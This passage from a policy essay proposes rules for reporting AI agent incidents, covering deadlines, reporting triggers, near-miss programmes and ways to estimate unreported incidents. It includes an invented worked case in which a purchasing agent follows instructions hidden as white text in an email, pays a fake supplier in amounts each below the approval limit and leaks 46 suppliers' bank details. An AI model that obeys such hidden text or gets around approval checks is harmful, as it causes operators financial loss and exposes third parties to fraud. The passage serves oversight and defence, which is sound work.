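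The SEC's four-day deadline runs from the company's own decision, so a company that takes six weeks to decide can still file on time. The rule requires only that it decide "without unreasonable delay", much the same wording that proved too loose in California's breach law. The deadline for an AI report should run from when any employee or automated alert first identifies the harm.

Bank trade associations want the SEC to withdraw its cyber incident rule, LexBlog reports, because companies have to publish before they understand the incident and shareholders then sue over what the filing left out. The associations set out proposals in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), after Atkins (2026) invited comments on how the SEC could stop requiring immaterial disclosures in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. Their objection is a good argument against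 publishing early reports but a weaker one against making them, because a confidential alert to a regulator would not mislead investors.

### An early alert, an interim report and a final report

The regulator should receive the report in three stages.

| Stage | Due after the harm is first identified | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Early alert | 72 hours | Operator, developer and agent version; dates of the incident and its discovery; what the agent did; who may be affected; whether it has stopped; date of the request to preserve logs |
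| Interim report | 30 days | Losses and number affected; the agent's instructions and permissions; safeguards and monitoring; likely causes, with the evidence for each; repairs so far |
| Final report | 90 days | Root causes and contributing factors; the developer's part; tests of the repairs; commitments; corrections to earlier versions |

The company should notify affected people as soon as it knows whom to tell and what they can do, without waiting for any of these stages. The public record should open with the interim report, since the company should have the basic facts right by then. Other operators should get a warning as soon as there is a precaution they can take, and should get the technical summary after the final report.

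The exact deadlines are a matter of judgment. The two studies that tested deadlines for breach notices found opposite results, and existing AI laws allow anything from 24 hours to 15 days. One practical reason to choose 72 hours is that a coming federal rule on cyberattacks uses it. A single incident at a utility can already require reports to several agencies with different deadlines and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*.

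### The critical infrastructure rule and the use of reports in court

That federal rule will implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Companies in sectors such as energy and water will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. The White House received the final version for review on 1 October 2026 and still had it on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

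The rule's final text is not public. Many companies asked for a narrower scope, and CISA held meetings in June to hear more comments. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, read the meetings as a sign of how the rule may change. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists the required contents of a report among the points companies may still want to dispute.

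The Act bars plaintiffs from using a required report, or drafts that a company made solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. They can still demand the logs, emails and other records that the company would have had anyway.

A similar limit would encourage candid reports on AI agents, but victims would then depend on the logs for evidence. The early alert should therefore include the date the operator asked the developer to keep those logs.

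CISA's new voluntary form, released in November, is also a useful model because companies use it to describe attacks in a standard vocabulary, which lets the agency recognise the same campaign at several companies. An AI form could do the same with a short list of failures, such as "followed instructions from an outsider", as long as companies were also asked to explain the failure in their own words.

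### Which incidents to report

A rule that covered every mistake would bury the serious ones. Suppose 5,000 operators use an agent, each sees ten trivial errors a month, and a regulator spends 20 minutes on each report:

5,000 × 10 × 12 = 600,000 reports a year

600,000 × ⅓ hour = 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time staff

The obvious solution is to require reports only of harmful incidents, but then somebody has to judge the harm. Companies have judged it badly in both directions. Under the SEC's rule, many seem to have reported incidents that did not matter. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied what managers did before cyberattacks at their companies became public. Where state law clearly required disclosure, managers were less likely to trade on the information first. Where the threshold was left more to their discretion, they tended to trade on attacks they had withheld. (The two studies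 of risk-of-harm exemptions in breach laws disagree, so they do not settle the question.)

It would be better to use triggers that a company can check without estimating harm. A report could be compulsory if an agent:

- paid out or lost $25,000 or more without authority, counting linked payments together
- sent personal or confidential information to someone who should not have it
- entered or changed another organisation's computer system without permission
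- got around a safeguard or hid what it had done

The $25,000 figure is arbitrary, and a regulator should revise it after seeing a year of reports. Any list will also miss some new kind of harm. If an incident outside the list injured somebody, the company could decide for itself whether to report it, but would have to keep a written record of its reasons, as New Jersey requires for data breaches. No breach study has tested triggers of this kind.

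Near misses need different treatment, because a company gains little by publicising a mistake that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim found that the American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. These programmes collect reports from the people who saw the mistake, not just from their employers. A similar programme for AI agents should be run by a body that cannot fine anyone. Each report needs only the agent's version, what nearly happened and what prevented it. A company might describe a real incident as a near miss to keep it quiet, so a report should lose its confidentiality if an outsider turns out to have been harmed.

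### How to find what companies do not report

Some companies will stay silent whatever the rule says. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6 percent in the month a withheld attack was discovered, but by 0.7 percent for disclosed attacks. Amir and colleagues see this as a sign that managers hide the worse attacks, and recommend stricter disclosure requirements.

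That is plausible, but investors may also have punished the concealment itself. And serious attacks are harder to keep secret, so the withheld attacks that outsiders found were probably worse than those nobody found, which are missing from the study.

A regulator can estimate how many incidents are missing if it also collects reports from victims and banks. Suppose companies report 120 incidents in a year, victims and banks report 80, and 32 incidents are on both lists. Companies reported 32 of the 80 incidents that the regulator knows about from other sources, or 40 percent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is

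120 ÷ 0.40 = 300

The two lists together contain 168 different incidents (120 + 80 − 32), so another 132 went unreported. The real number of unreported incidents is probably higher, because large losses are more likely than small ones to appear on both lists.

People outside the company need an easy way to report incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also found some. Outsiders were also the first to report two of the three well-documented agent incidents of 2026. A regulator could also find incidents that no victim had noticed by inspecting the logs of a few operators chosen at random. These methods are untested for AI agents.

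### An invented incident, reported in full

This example is invented. Ketterby Ovens, a manufacturer with 320 employees, uses a purchasing agent called Pellowick Buyer, made by Pellowick Software. On 2 March 2027 the agent receives an email that looks like a packaging company's price list. The email also contains instructions in white text on a white background, which the agent can read but people cannot see. The agent adds a false supplier, Norvane Packaging, and pays it three times over the next week. It also emails the bank details of 46 genuine suppliers to the fraudster.

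Each payment is below $25,000, but together they come to more than twice that, so Ketterby has to report them. The leaked bank details would have required a report anyway.

Ketterby discovers the payments on 16 March and sends its early alert on 18 March. In the alert, it writes that somebody has probably stolen an employee's password, but that it has not confirmed this. It sends the interim report on 14 April and the final report on 10 June. The regulator sees all of the following.

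| Item | Ketterby's and Pellowick's answers | First reported |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, developer and agent | Ketterby Ovens; Pellowick Software; Pellowick Buyer 3.2 | Alert |
| Dates | First false payment on 2 March at 9:17 a.m.; discovered on 16 March at 10:30 a.m. | Alert |
| Who discovered it | A purchasing clerk who could not match a payment to a delivery | Alert |
| What the agent did | Paid Norvane $18,400 on 2 March, $22,750 on 4 March and $21,300 on 9 March; emailed 46 suppliers' bank details to an outside address | Alert |
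| Logs | Ketterby asked Pellowick to preserve them on 16 March; none are missing | Alert |
| Losses | $62,450 paid, $21,300 recovered by the bank, $41,150 lost by Ketterby; no supplier has reported a loss | Interim |
| Instructions | "Add new suppliers as needed and pay invoices by their due date" | Interim |
| Permissions | Could add suppliers, send email and make payments, using its own login | Interim |
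| Safeguards | An employee had to approve any invoice above $25,000, but each false invoice was smaller; Ketterby had never turned on an optional check of new suppliers | Interim |
| Monitoring | Nobody read the agent's log; staff compared payments with deliveries every two weeks | Interim |
| Response time | 14 days to notice, then 50 minutes to cut off the agent's access to the bank | Interim |
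| Trigger | Hidden instructions in the email of 2 March | Interim |
| Root causes | The agent could add a supplier and pay it without a second check; it could send bank details outside the company | Final |
| Contributing factor | Pellowick's software passed the hidden text to the model without marking it as an outsider's words | Final |
| Evidence | The agent paid Norvane in 164 of 200 replays with the original email and in none of 200 without the hidden text | Final |
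| Still unknown | Who sent the email, and why the agent ignored the instructions in 36 replays | Final |
| Scale | The agent paid 2,140 invoices between 1 January and 16 March, three of them false | Final |
| Other operators | 1,150 of Pellowick's 1,800 customers had left the new-supplier check off, which was the default; two others received the same email | Final |
| Earlier warnings | A customer reported a similar payment in January, and Pellowick treated it as that customer's mistake | Final |
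| Repairs | Employees make all payments until July; Pellowick has warned every customer; with the check on, the agent paid nothing in 200 replays | Final |
| Risk of the repairs | New suppliers may wait longer for their money; Ketterby records each delay | Final |
| Correction | Nobody stole a password, as the early alert had suggested | Interim |

The replays make it very likely that the hidden text caused the payments.

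The final report also contains a commitment for each root cause.

| | Ketterby's commitment | Pellowick's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Payments to new suppliers without a check | Bank details sent outside the company |
| Action | An employee phones each new supplier, on a number found independently, before the first payment | The agent cannot send bank details outside the operator's company unless the operator changes the default |
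| Responsible person | Finance director | Head of security |
| In force from | 1 July 2027 | 15 July 2027 |
| Test | An outside accountant submits 40 false suppliers in July, on dates it chooses | An outside security firm sends 500 emails with hidden instructions by the end of July |
| Measure | The agent pays none of them, and genuine suppliers wait no more than two extra working days | No bank details leave, and at least 99 percent of ordinary orders still go out |
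| Evidence | The accountant publishes the results by 13 August, without needing Ketterby's consent | The security firm publishes the results by 13 August, without needing Pellowick's consent |
| If the test fails | The agent loses access to the bank until it passes a new test | Pellowick turns off email to outsiders by default until the agent passes |

The 46 suppliers see none of this. Ketterby found the email containing their details on 17 March and wrote to them two days later:

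> On 2 March our purchasing software sent your company's name and bank account number to a fraudster, who may now pretend to be you. Please tell your customers today that your bank details have not changed, then ask your bank to watch for unusual payments. To check that this letter is genuine, call us on the number printed on your last purchase order.

Other developers and operators receive a technical summary, which leaves out Ketterby's name and the exact wording of the hidden instructions:

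> Pellowick Buyer 3.2 followed instructions hidden in an email. It added a false supplier, paid that supplier three times and sent out other suppliers' bank details. A $25,000 approval limit did not stop the payments because it applied to each invoice separately. Its users should turn on the new-supplier check and stop the agent from emailing bank details to outsiders. Users of other agents should test whether theirs obey text that people cannot see.

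The public record does name both companies:

> In March 2027, a purchasing agent operated by Ketterby Ovens and developed by Pellowick Software paid a fraudster $62,450, of which the bank recovered $21,300, and leaked 46 suppliers' bank details. Ketterby took 14 days to notice. The agent could pay new suppliers without a second check, which Pellowick offered but left off by default. Each company has made one commitment, with test results due by 13 August.

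A competitor could easily match the technical summary to the public entry and work out that the summary is about Ketterby. So leaving out a company's name protects it only when there is no public entry, as with a near miss.

One of the other two companies that received the email had turned on the new-supplier check, and an employee rejected Norvane before the agent could pay it. That company's confidential near-miss report gave the regulator evidence from outside Pellowick's replays that the check could stop the fraud.
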